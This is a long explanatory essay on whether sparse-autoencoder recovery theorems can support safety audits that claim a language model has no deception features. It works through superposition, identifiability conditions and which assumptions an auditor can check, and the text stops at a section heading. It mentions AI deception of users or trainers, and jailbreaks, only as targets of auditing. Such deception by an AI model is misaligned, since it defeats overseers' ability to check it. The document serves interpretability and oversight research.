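# What identifiability guarantees with uncheckable assumptions are worth to AI safety audits

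## What does an enumerative safety audit claim, and what is a recovery guarantee?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Part of the motive is safety. Testing a language model on ten thousand prompts shows a developer how it behaves on those prompts, but it is harder to learn whether the model would deceive its users in a situation nobody thought to test. Some researchers hope to find out by studying the network's internals.

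Several of the methods for doing so come with a theorem that, roughly, the method recovers what is really there if the internals meet certain conditions. Usually nobody can check the most important of these conditions on a real model, so such a theorem may be less useful than it sounds for auditing, which here means examining a model for dangerous properties.

### Features and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model popular in this kind of research, the list has 512 numbers. We can picture the vector as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space.

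A feature is a property or variable that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Most work in the field assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defend this view as the natural one for networks that consist mostly of linear operations, but they concede that "feature" is hard to define. They consider three working definitions and write with one of them in mind, that a feature is roughly anything that would get its own neuron in a large enough network. Any claim about a model's "true features" depends on a definition of this sort.

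If every feature had its own neuron, an auditor could list the features by going through the neurons one at a time. This seems to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are almost perpendicular. Features stored this way rarely interfere with each other if they are seldom active together.

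Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a setting where they already knew the features. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, then trained a small network to compress these inputs through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature always active, the network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser (more often zero), the network began to represent extra ones, which a purely linear network never did. It arranged them at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more elaborate patterns.

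The researchers say it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. But the incentive should be strong in a language model. They point out that people with a modest public presence, such as several of the researchers, presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, yet language models have still learned about them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to undo the superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the assumption that each activation vector x is a sum of a few unknown feature directions out of a large set. The SAE has to find the directions. It learns a dictionary, which is a list of directions called atoms, usually many more of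 them than the activation space has dimensions. For each activation vector it computes a code, the list of atom strengths for that input, by multiplying the vector by a matrix, adding a constant to each result and setting anything negative to zero. It then adds up the atoms in the proportions given by the code, which yields a reconstruction x̂. Training reduces the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + α · (sum of the code's strengths)

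where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. The number α sets the balance between them.

Suppose, for a case small enough to do by hand, that activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The model produces the activation (3, 4). One way to write it uses a single atom:

(3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with the code (0, 0, 5).

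Another uses the other two:

(3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with the code (3, 4, 0).

Both codes have zero reconstruction error. The strengths sum to 5 in the single-atom code and 7 in the other, so the loss is lower for the single atom. That choice is right if the network had one feature active and wrong if it had two, and we can't tell which from the pair of numbers (3, 4), so choosing the sparser code relies on an assumption about how the network uses its features.

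In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries included atoms for the Golden Gate Bridge and neuroscience, as well as for security holes in code, lying and power-seeking.

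The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct also affects the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

### Why the same activations fit many sets of directions

The ambiguity in the worked example is one instance of a more general difficulty, which already arises without superposition. Take a network with two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and turn both directions through the same angle to get (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Here are four activations, written in terms of each pair:

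| Activation | Strengths on the original pair | Strengths on the rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 3 and −4 |
| (0, 5) | 0 and 5 | 4 and 3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1.2 and −1.6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 and 3 | 2.4 and 1.8 |

Either pair rebuilds all four activations perfectly, and so would any other rotation. In 512 dimensions too, a change in the strengths can offset a change in the directions and leave the sum the same. An auditor therefore cannot use reconstruction error to determine which set of directions the network uses.

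A model's behaviour doesn't always determine which of its coordinate axes are special. Elhage and colleagues show that applying any invertible transformation to a model's word embeddings (the vectors in which it first encodes tokens), and the inverse transformation to the weights that multiply them, gives a model that computes the same outputs with entirely different axes. Layers that apply a nonlinear function to each number separately do have special axes, but features often don't line up with them.

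Singling out one set requires a further criterion, and the table suggests sparsity. Each activation has one nonzero strength on the original pair and two on the rotated pair. The absolute strengths total 15 on the original pair and 21 on the rotated one, so a method that looks for sparse codes will pick the original. This works because the four activations lie along two lines. If they had formed a round cloud, as two independent bell-curve (Gaussian) variables of equal spread do, every rotation would have looked the same and no statistic could have singled one out.

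Independent component analysis (ICA), a technique much older than SAEs, exploits the same property by searching for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. Cunningham and colleagues explain why this might work on a language model. Activations along a random direction combine interference from many features, so by the central limit theorem their distribution should be roughly bell-shaped. A real feature is zero nearly all the time and occasionally large, so its distribution should have heavier tails. They found some support for this idea, as atoms with more skewed and heavier-tailed activations were easier to interpret, but the correlations were weak, around 0.2.

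They also found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as they varied the sparsity penalty, without the kink one might expect if one setting were uniquely right. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activation space into sparse parts, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments.

### The proposal to list every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted to undo superposition largely for safety reasons. They hoped for grounds to believe that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought the most promising route was to identify all of its features. This would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", meaning a way to make claims about every feature in the model. They argued that this would be a large step towards being able to say that certain types of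 circuits do not exist in the model. A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out some computation. Identifying all the features might also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. Cunningham and colleagues call this ambition "enumerative safety", credit it to Elhage and colleagues, and describe it as a dream.

Elhage and colleagues would like to claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. They remark in a note that showing there is no "deceptive behavior" feature at all "isn't quite what we want", since a model that represents the world will have to represent unsavoury conduct too. A model that can follow the plot of *Othello*, for example, has some representation of deceit. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn, about the lying and power-seeking atoms they found, that knowing about lies, being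 able to lie and actually lying are different things. Like the claim that no deception feature exists, the claim about circuits requires a complete list, because an auditor must have all the deception features to show that none of them takes part in a given circuit.

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, restated the idea the following year in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He contrasts claims such as "a model will never lie" with the usual concern of machine learning, which is average performance over some distribution of inputs. Safety is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any that the developers have seen. A complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to cover everything the model could do, if researchers could solve superposition and scale the analysis to very large networks. Olah calls this vague and highly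 speculative, but the hope has persisted. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions. Blocking all of them would require the same kind of completeness.

It is worth writing the inference out. Let F be the set of features in the model, L the list that the auditor has obtained, and H the kind of feature the auditor is worried about. By reading the list with care the auditor can establish that

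no member of L belongs to H.

The conclusion the auditor wants is that

no member of F belongs to H.

To get from one to the other, the auditor needs to know that L contains every member of F that could belong to H. Examining L more closely cannot establish this, but a theorem about the method that produced L might.

### Exclusion audits and search audits

Alignment researchers distinguish two goals for interpretability, which some call best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a part of the network and working out what it does, such as what a neuron responds to, or what an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) copies and from where. The researcher can choose the parts that look tractable. Worst-case transparency means determining whether something exists anywhere in the network, such as a part that detects cats or one that computes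 how to mislead the people training it. The researcher can't limit this search to tractable parts, because the thing in question may sit in a part that nobody has managed to interpret, or in an interaction between parts that each look harmless. It may also become active only in circumstances that are very hard to simulate.

One confirmed example is enough to show that something exists in a network, but showing that it doesn't exist requires covering the whole network. The kind of audit depends on which of these the auditor wants to show.

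In an exclusion audit, the auditor concludes that the model has no harmful feature of a stated kind. This requires completeness, at least for features of that kind. An SAE that recovers 99% of the model's features is of very little use to an exclusion auditor if the harmful one is in the remaining 1%. A search audit succeeds if the auditor finds evidence of a problem and can then confirm it by other means, such as writing a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour. The same SAE might work very well for a search audit, and so might one that recovers a tenth of the features, if that tenth includes something that leads to the problem.

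The features an SAE misses may be the ones that matter to an auditor, because an SAE learns from its training activations and those features may be rare in them. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe safety as a "low-frequency concept domain" and note that nobody has yet explored when SAEs capture its features in the finest detail.

### Identifiability, and being consistently wrong

Theorems about identifiability might fill the gap between L and F. In classical statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would determine all its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the parameters but not what the network computes. Researchers have therefore recently studied when the data determine a network's representations up to a simple change, such as a reordering.

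Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, point out that earlier results had run two properties together. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs of a method give the same answer, up to trivial changes. In their definition, if f and f′ are the representations from any two runs that reach the best possible loss, there is some permitted transformation h for which

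‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε.

This means that applying h to the second representation brings it within a small tolerance ε of the first on essentially every input. The property is stronger when fewer choices of h are allowed. If h can be any rotation, two runs can satisfy the property and still return completely different directions, which is useless to someone who wants to read the directions one by one. If h can only reorder the directions and flip their signs, the two runs have found the same list of directions.

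Structural identifiability adds that the answer matches the truth. The definition has the same form, but u, the unobserved thing that the method is meant to recover, takes the place of the second run:

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

Nelson and colleagues use u for the hidden factors behind the data, such as biological differences between cells in microscope images. In an SAE audit, the data are the model's activations, and u is the model's own features.

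Structural identifiability more or less implies statistical identifiability, because if every run lands close to the truth, all the runs land close to one another. The reverse is not true. For example, a network could have two features, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are active equally often and equally strongly but never together. A method that returns the direction in which the activations have the greatest mean square, followed by the perpendicular direction, will give roughly (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), apart from signs. With enough data, running it again on fresh activations or another machine will give the same answer. But neither direction is a feature of the network. The method is stable but wrong every time, because it can only return perpendicular directions and the features are not perpendicular.

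An auditor can test statistical identifiability without knowing the true factors, by training a model twice and comparing the results. Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of independently trained models, including two copies of Pythia-160M, and measured how much of the rotation between the copies ICA could remove without supervision. ICA closed about a quarter of the gap between the best reordering and the best rotation for the Pythia pair, and nearly 60% for some image models. Testing structural identifiability would require knowing the true factors, u, which are what the auditor of a production language model is trying to find.

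So the step from consistent to correct rests on assumptions about how the activations arise or what the features are like. Some of these assumptions are hard to check even in principle. One well-known result requires the variation in the training data to spread evenly in every direction of the hidden factors, and Nelson and colleagues observe that nobody can validate this condition without access to those factors. They say the primary limitation of their own work is the difficulty of testing its main assumption, that the network stretches or squeezes distances only by a limited amount.

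A theorem of this kind guarantees that a method recovers the true features if certain stated assumptions, A, hold. An exclusion auditor might have an SAE dictionary that comes out the same on every run, a careful reading of its atoms that found nothing harmful, and a correct proof that if A holds, the dictionary contains all of the model's features. The auditor can then conclude that if A holds, the model has no harmful feature of the kind in question. The people deciding whether to release the model want that conclusion without the condition. How useful is the proof to them when nobody can check A?

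## What do the recovery theorems assume and prove?

The value of a conditional guarantee depends partly on how strong its condition is. Most of the theorems that bear on SAEs assume that each activation vector x equals Dz, where D is the network's own dictionary, with one atom for each true feature, and z is a code with few nonzero entries. The auditor sees many activations and has to work out both D and the codes. The theorems differ in how they require the features to behave and in which rival explanations of the activations they exclude.

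### When sparse codes determine the dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, suppose that D has m atoms, of which at most k are active on any input. They ask when another dictionary of m atoms could reproduce the same activations with equally sparse codes. Some dictionaries always can, since we can reorder D's atoms, or double an atom's length and halve its strength. If every such dictionary differs from D only by reordering and rescaling, they say the data have a unique sparse coding.

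Their condition on D, the "spark condition", comes from compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. It requires that two different k-sparse codes (codes with at most k nonzero entries) never produce the same activation. Since the difference between two such codes has up to 2k nonzero entries, this means any 2k atoms must be linearly independent.

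Take three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose that exactly one atom is active on each input, so k = 1. The spark condition then requires only that no two atoms lie along the same line, which is true here. An auditor sees the activations (2, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−1.5, −2.6). Any rival dictionary that fits these points with three atoms, one active at a time, must have, for each point, an atom along the line through that point and the origin. These three lines are different, so each rival atom lines up with exactly one true atom, and the auditor has recovered three features from a two-dimensional space.

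The set of atoms active on an input is its support. When a support contains several atoms, an activation can lie anywhere in the subspace they span, so the proof has to match subspaces before it can match atoms. Hillar and Sommer take enough activations from each support that, in any alternative coding, at least k of them must also share a support. Those k activations span the whole true subspace, so the alternative coding's subspace must coincide with it. A lemma then shows that if all the subspaces match, the atoms do too, roughly because two subspaces with one atom in common meet only along that atom's line.

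This way of counting requires a lot of data. The theorem guarantees uniqueness from k·C(m, k)² suitably chosen codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. With 20 atoms and 2 active at a time, there are 190 possible supports and the theorem needs 72,200 activations. Hillar and Sommer show that if the strengths are random, three activations from each support, or 570 in total, are almost certain to be enough. But a modestly sized SAE dictionary, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports, and no collection of text could supply even one activation from each. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) later showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that far fewer supports can suffice, and that the result can hold despite noise.

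Noise matters because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. A dictionary can satisfy the spark condition even if two very different codes produce almost the same activation, and a small error would then confuse them. The restricted isometry property (RIP) leaves a margin. A dictionary has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse code z, so that an activation is about as long as its code. If this holds for codes with up to 2k nonzero entries and δ is below 1, then two k-sparse codes a distance r apart produce activations at least √(1 − δ)·r apart.

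In the triangle, the code with strength 1 on both a and b has squared length 2, and its activation (0.5, 0.87) has squared length 1. The code with strengths 1 and −1 also has squared length 2, but its activation has squared length 3. These are the extreme cases for two atoms, so δ = 0.5. With three atoms active the property fails, because a + b + c = 0 and the code (1, 1, 1) therefore produces an activation of zero.

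### Features that always appear together

Now suppose that a and b are always active together, with equal strengths. Every activation they produce is then a multiple of a + b = (0.5, 0.87). The auditor sees points along a single line and, however much data of this kind they collect, will infer a single feature whose direction is neither a's nor b's.

It helps less than one might hope if the strengths vary. The activations then spread over the wedge between a and b, which reveals the plane that contains the two atoms but not where in the plane they lie. With strengths of 2 and 1, for example,

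2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87).

If we replace b with (−1, 0.87), we can write the same activation as

2.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87).

The replacement works for any pair of strengths if we add half of b's strength to a's. Both dictionaries use two atoms on every input, so counting active atoms gives no reason to prefer the true one. The auditor could look for the narrowest wedge that contains all the points, but its edges will match a and b only if each atom is sometimes negligible relative to the other.

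The same rewriting works in 512 dimensions, even if a and b are exactly perpendicular. The spark condition and RIP are conditions on the dictionary, and a dictionary can satisfy both and still not be recoverable from data in which two of its features always occur together. Any recovery theorem therefore also needs an assumption about which features occur together.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss this rewriting for a narrow feature like "jazz" that might be active only when a broader feature like "music" is active. They point out that the rewritten features are active on exactly the same inputs as the originals. This is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who only wants to know when a feature is active, but an auditor who wants to suppress the narrow feature needs its direction and may have the wrong one.

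### When the number of features is unknown

Hillar and Sommer compare the true dictionary only with rival dictionaries that have the same number of atoms, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) let the number vary. A larger dictionary might split a feature for dogs into one for large dogs and one for small dogs, and they don't want to count this as a failure. They treat a rival as equivalent to the true dictionary if its atoms can be divided into groups, one for each true feature, so that some positive combination of the atoms in each group points in nearly the same direction as that group's feature. The true dictionary is then the smallest one that fits.

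The theorems assume that feature strengths are never negative and that the number of features active on an input stays bounded, however many features the network has. They also assume that each feature has a reasonable average strength on the inputs where it appears, and that the atoms are nearly perpendicular to one another. The most demanding assumption is that, for any two of the n features, i and j, the share of i's inputs on which j also appears is far below 1/√n.

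With a million features, 1/√n is 0.1%, so "San Francisco" would have to be active on far less than 0.1% of the tokens where "Golden Gate Bridge" is active. A network that represents both a topic and a narrower topic within it violates the condition, because the narrow feature is never active without the broad one. Language models probably contain many such pairs.

Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that every rival that also meets them either reproduces the true dictionary or splits its features, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. The proof constructs a linear transformation that approximately undoes the mixing of features. We can see why such a transformation should exist by averaging all the activations where "Golden Gate Bridge" is present. Each other feature appears in only a few of them, so the average points roughly along the "Golden Gate Bridge" atom.

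Even if the activations determine the features, training might not find them. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about a simplified version of their training algorithm. With high probability, after a bounded number of steps, the algorithm has learned a closely aligned atom for each true feature. This theorem requires more assumptions, including that the true features are random Gaussian vectors and that none is much rarer than the most common one. The rarity assumption is a problem for an audit, since a harmful feature may be very rare in the activations on which the SAE trains.

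The researchers tested the role of co-occurrence on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them active at a time. As the theory predicts, the share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or one in sixteen. But the theory greatly overestimates how large the SAE needs to be. By the researchers' approximation, the training theorem would require about a million times as many atoms as features in this setting, or 256 million, while they used only 2,048. They attribute this kind of gap to a simplification in the proof, which treats the atoms as learning independently. In practice, once one atom has learned a feature, the others are less likely to learn it.

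### How sparse the features have to be

Cui, Zhang and colleagues are less optimistic in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They study an SAE that measures how far an activation points along each atom, sets negative results to zero, and uses the rest as its code. Its loss is the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. They assume that the true features are independent and that each is zero with the same probability S. Their first theorem covers dictionaries whose overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or polygons, the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models. For these dictionaries, the best SAE is the one whose atoms are the true atoms.

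Even with the right atoms, an SAE can produce the wrong codes. Cui and colleagues give an example using the triangle of atoms, turned so that one of them points straight up. All three are active, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives the activation (0.17, 0.3). The SAE's code for it is (0.3, 0, 0), which misses two active features and gives the other less than half its true strength. A better encoder could not have recovered the true strengths either, because the three atoms sum to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation.

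The example also raises a doubt about the theorem. The code (0.3, 0, 0) reconstructs (0, 0.3), which misses the sideways part of the activation. An SAE with four atoms, pointing up, down, left and right, would reconstruct every activation in the plane perfectly, and the theorem allows the SAE to have more atoms than there are features. So the true atoms cannot be the best solution here, contrary to the theorem as stated. If anything, this is worse for recovery, because the SAE with the lowest loss has atoms that mostly match no feature. We could also rotate all four atoms together by any angle without increasing the loss.

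Cui and colleagues prove recovery in the limit as S approaches 1, when hardly any input has more than one active feature. Projecting an input onto each atom then gives the right strength for the active feature and, if no two atoms are less than 90 degrees apart, zero or a negative number for every other feature. If the SAE also has exactly as many atoms as there are features, the true dictionary is its only optimal solution.

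The requirement about angles is restrictive, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart. A network with 512-dimensional activations could therefore have no more than 1,024 features. This allows some superposition, but far less than researchers have in mind when they train an SAE with millions of atoms.

### Why a smaller dictionary needs longer codes

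An auditor has to choose how many atoms an SAE may use on each input as well as how many it has in total, and a rival dictionary might economise on one at the expense of the other. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on this trade. They assume that every activation is exactly Dz, where D has M atoms, at most K of them are active, and strengths are never negative. They need only the lower half of RIP, namely that

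‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every v with up to 2K nonzero entries. They impose the same bound on rivals, according to the rivals' own sparsity.

They also assume that the features are "rich". This means that for every set of K features, some inputs activate no other features, and the K features' strengths on these inputs vary enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

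Under these assumptions, any dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least K atoms on some input. If it has M atoms and uses at most K per input, it must be the true dictionary, up to the order of the atoms. The new part of the result is that if it has fewer than M atoms, it must use at least 2K of them on some input.

The dictionary from the earlier SAE example, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), illustrates the trade. Suppose one atom is active at a time, so K = 1. If we drop (0.6, 0.8), we can still describe every activation exactly, but (3, 4) now takes two atoms instead of one. The theorem implies that we can't get a better trade in larger dictionaries. For example, we can't save a few atoms out of a million by using 11 per input instead of 10.

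The proof connects each true atom to the rival atoms needed to build it. If a rival uses fewer than 2K atoms per input, any group of up to 2K true atoms connects to at least as many rival atoms. Peng and colleagues show that the same then holds for groups of every size. Hall's theorem, a classical result in combinatorics, implies that each true atom can be paired with a different rival atom, so the rival must have at least M atoms.

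The theorem does not exclude rivals that have more than M atoms and use K or more per input. An auditor who doesn't know M may well train an SAE that is too large and end up with one of these rivals. The richness assumption is also hard to believe if taken literally, because it requires inputs for every set of K features, including combinations that make no sense, such as "the whole text is in French" with "the whole text is in English". The match also has to be exact, while real SAEs leave an error. Peng and colleagues treat approximate dictionaries in a separate theorem, under which the most common features come first. They acknowledge that one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis it starts from.

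### Two SAEs trained on the same activations

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) aims only for statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability. For an SAE, this means that independent runs agree on both the codes and the dictionary.

Agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes, as they show with an impossibility theorem. Its essence fits in a plane. Suppose that the atoms include (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), with two allowed per input. Then

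(7, 7) = 7 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8).

Two SAEs with this dictionary can reconstruct the activation equally well but share no active atoms. If an auditor had labelled one pair of atoms as harmless and the other as suspicious, the verdict on this input would depend on which SAE the auditor trained.

The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but it does not show that real ones are like this. In the construction, with k atoms active at a time, every atom lies in the same k-dimensional subspace. To match this, an SAE with 40 active atoms on 768-dimensional activations would have to use only 40 of the dimensions.

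Nelson and colleagues then give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly determined. The main condition, approximate RIP, is weaker than ordinary RIP, which has to hold for every possible combination of atoms. Approximate RIP has to hold only for combinations that arise from the SAE's codes. For any two inputs, the RIP inequality must hold for all codes that use only atoms in the support of at least one of them. If (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) never occur in the data's supports, it doesn't matter how close together they are.

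The recovery theorems make two assumptions about how atoms combine. First, for every atom, some pair of observed supports must share that atom and no other, which rules out atoms that always appear together. Second, within each support, the strengths must vary freely enough to fill all k dimensions. The theorems also require the reconstruction error to be small on every input and the activations to have bounded length.

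The conclusion is that we can pair off the atoms of the two dictionaries, flipping signs where necessary, so that each atom d of one and its partner d′ in the other satisfy

‖d − d′‖ ≤ 2(1 + 2/α)η, with η = 2√k·ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the largest reconstruction error and ζ measures how varied the strengths are. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as δ, the level of approximate RIP, gets worse. A similar bound applies to the codes. Both bounds go to zero as ε does, if nothing else changes.

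The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's but allows for error at each step. Approximate RIP keeps the subspaces of different supports apart, so if both SAEs reconstruct well, each subspace in one must lie close to a subspace in the other. To match an atom, the proof uses two supports that share only that atom, along with their counterparts in the other SAE. Those counterparts also share exactly one atom, which is matched to the original.

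"Small" error is a severe requirement here. The theorem needs ε to be at most

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)),

and ζ cannot be larger than the codes themselves. With 40 active atoms and a perfect δ of zero, this works out at an error of no more than about 0.7% of the length of the longest activation, on every input. The unexplained variance of up to 35% in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs corresponds to errors more than half as long as a typical activation, measured from the mean.

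The proof also needed a repair. After a conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their assumption about varied strengths was too weak to support the proof, and replaced it with a stronger one. Lean has checked the main argument, but they proved by hand the step that leads into it from the new assumption. They also found that one other assumption and part of another were unnecessary. For auditors, this shows that a theorem's list of conditions can be wrong, although machine checking should make such errors less common.

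Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim that they recover a particular ground truth or that the agreement between SAEs will extend to inputs unlike the training data. But their argument does not seem to require the second dictionary to come from training. If we replaced it with the network's true features, the theorem would guarantee that the SAE had found them, provided that the true features also met the conditions, with the same number of atoms and the same number active per input. An auditor can at least partly check whether the SAE has these properties, but cannot examine the true features.

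### The assumptions side by side

The table leaves out the impossibility theorem, which establishes only that a bad dictionary exists.

| Theorem | Assumptions about the atoms | Assumptions about how features occur | Fit to the activations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, uniqueness | Any 2k are linearly independent | At most k active; enough varied examples of every support | Exact | Any rival with m atoms and k-sparse codes is the true dictionary, reordered and rescaled |
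| Chen and colleagues, identifiability | Nearly perpendicular | Bounded number active; positive, non-negligible strengths; co-occurrence far below 1/√n | Exact | Rivals that meet the same conditions match the true features or split them |
| Chen and colleagues, training | Random Gaussian directions | As above, and no feature much rarer than the commonest | Exact | A simplified algorithm finds every feature, if the SAE is wide enough |
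| Cui and colleagues, extreme sparsity | All at least 90 degrees apart | Independent; almost never two active together | Exact in the limit | The best SAE recovers the features, and is unique if it has the right number of atoms |
| Peng and colleagues, efficient dictionaries | Lower half of RIP | At most K active; every set of K occurs, with varied strengths | Exact | A smaller exact rival uses at least 2K atoms on some input |
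| Nelson and colleagues, near-identifiability | Approximate RIP in both SAEs | Supports that isolate each atom; varied strengths | Small error on every input | Two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes |

These conditions are sufficient, but the theorems do not show that they are necessary. A method may still find the true features when some conditions fail. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that, in the classical case, some or all of the atoms can remain recoverable even if the dictionary violates the spark condition or the researcher overestimates the dictionary's size. In synthetic experiments, Chen and colleagues found successful recovery at settings their theorem does not cover, and they note that the theorem was not meant to rule such cases out.

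If an auditor finds that a condition fails on the model, the guarantee no longer applies, but the SAE's list of features may still be right. The exception is perfect co-occurrence, where the rewriting of a and b defeats any method that relies only on sparsity.

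## Which assumptions can be checked on the audited model?

An auditor with access to a production model can collect its activations and train SAEs on them, which is enough to measure some of the theorems' conditions directly. The auditor can also refute the claim that an SAE has found the true features, by showing that something the claim implies is false, but can't confirm it. Other assumptions can't be confirmed or refuted by any analysis of the collected activations.

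| Assumption | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| The reconstruction error is small on every input | Measure it on sampled inputs |
| The SAE's dictionary satisfies approximate RIP, and its codes isolate each atom | Measure this on sampled codes |
| The SAE has found the one true dictionary | Refute it, if SAEs with other seeds, sizes or training data disagree |
| Activations are sparse sums of the network's features | Nothing direct |
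| The SAE allows the right number of active features | Look for traces of a wrong choice |
| The conditions also hold on inputs that nobody sampled | Nothing |

### Measuring the SAE itself

Reconstruction error is the easiest condition to check, and current SAEs are far from meeting it. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on 512 million tokens, using Pythia-160M activations scaled to length 1. The most accurate SAE had an average squared error of 0.148, so a typical error was about 38% of the activation's length. Their theorem allows an error of less than 1% of that length when 40 atoms are active, as they were here.

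A modest error is also poor evidence that the atoms are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on data generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. Four popular kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity, explained about 71% of the variance, which is in the range of the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. It was a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

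The next experiment used real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. SAEs trained with atoms that had to stay close to random starting directions lost only about 6% of the explained variance.

Approximate RIP takes more work to check. For any set of atoms, an auditor can compute the matrix of their dot products and its eigenvalues, which describe how far the atoms stretch or shrink the squared length of a code. If the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, every eigenvalue is 1. If two atoms of length 1 are 120 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5, so δ is 0.5. Nelson and colleagues take the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to an input, twice as many as the SAE finally uses, and average (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ. On Pythia-160M, an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.183, and one trained with a penalty on this score scored 0.114. Random directions in a space of this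 size would score about 0.10, so by this measure the penalised dictionary is almost as well spread out as a random one.

However, a dictionary can have a good average and still fail completely. Suppose 79 of the 80 atoms are perpendicular to each other and the last is a copy of one of them. The eigenvalues are then 0, 2 and seventy-eight 1s, and the score is 2/80 = 0.025, far better than any of the Pythia dictionaries. But δ is 1, and no method could determine how to divide the strength between the two identical atoms. The auditor can guard against this by checking the smallest eigenvalue, which takes little computation for 80 atoms. The condition must also hold for every pair of inputs, which is much harder to check because a million tokens make about 500 billion pairs. The auditor can use a random sample of pairs to put a limit on how often the condition fails for similar text, but not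 to show that it never fails.

The requirement that codes isolate each atom is easier to establish. For each atom, the auditor needs to find only one pair of inputs whose codes share that atom and no other.

All of this concerns the dictionary the SAE learned, not the network's own features, which the auditor can't examine. Nelson and colleagues therefore study agreement between runs.

### Agreement between training runs

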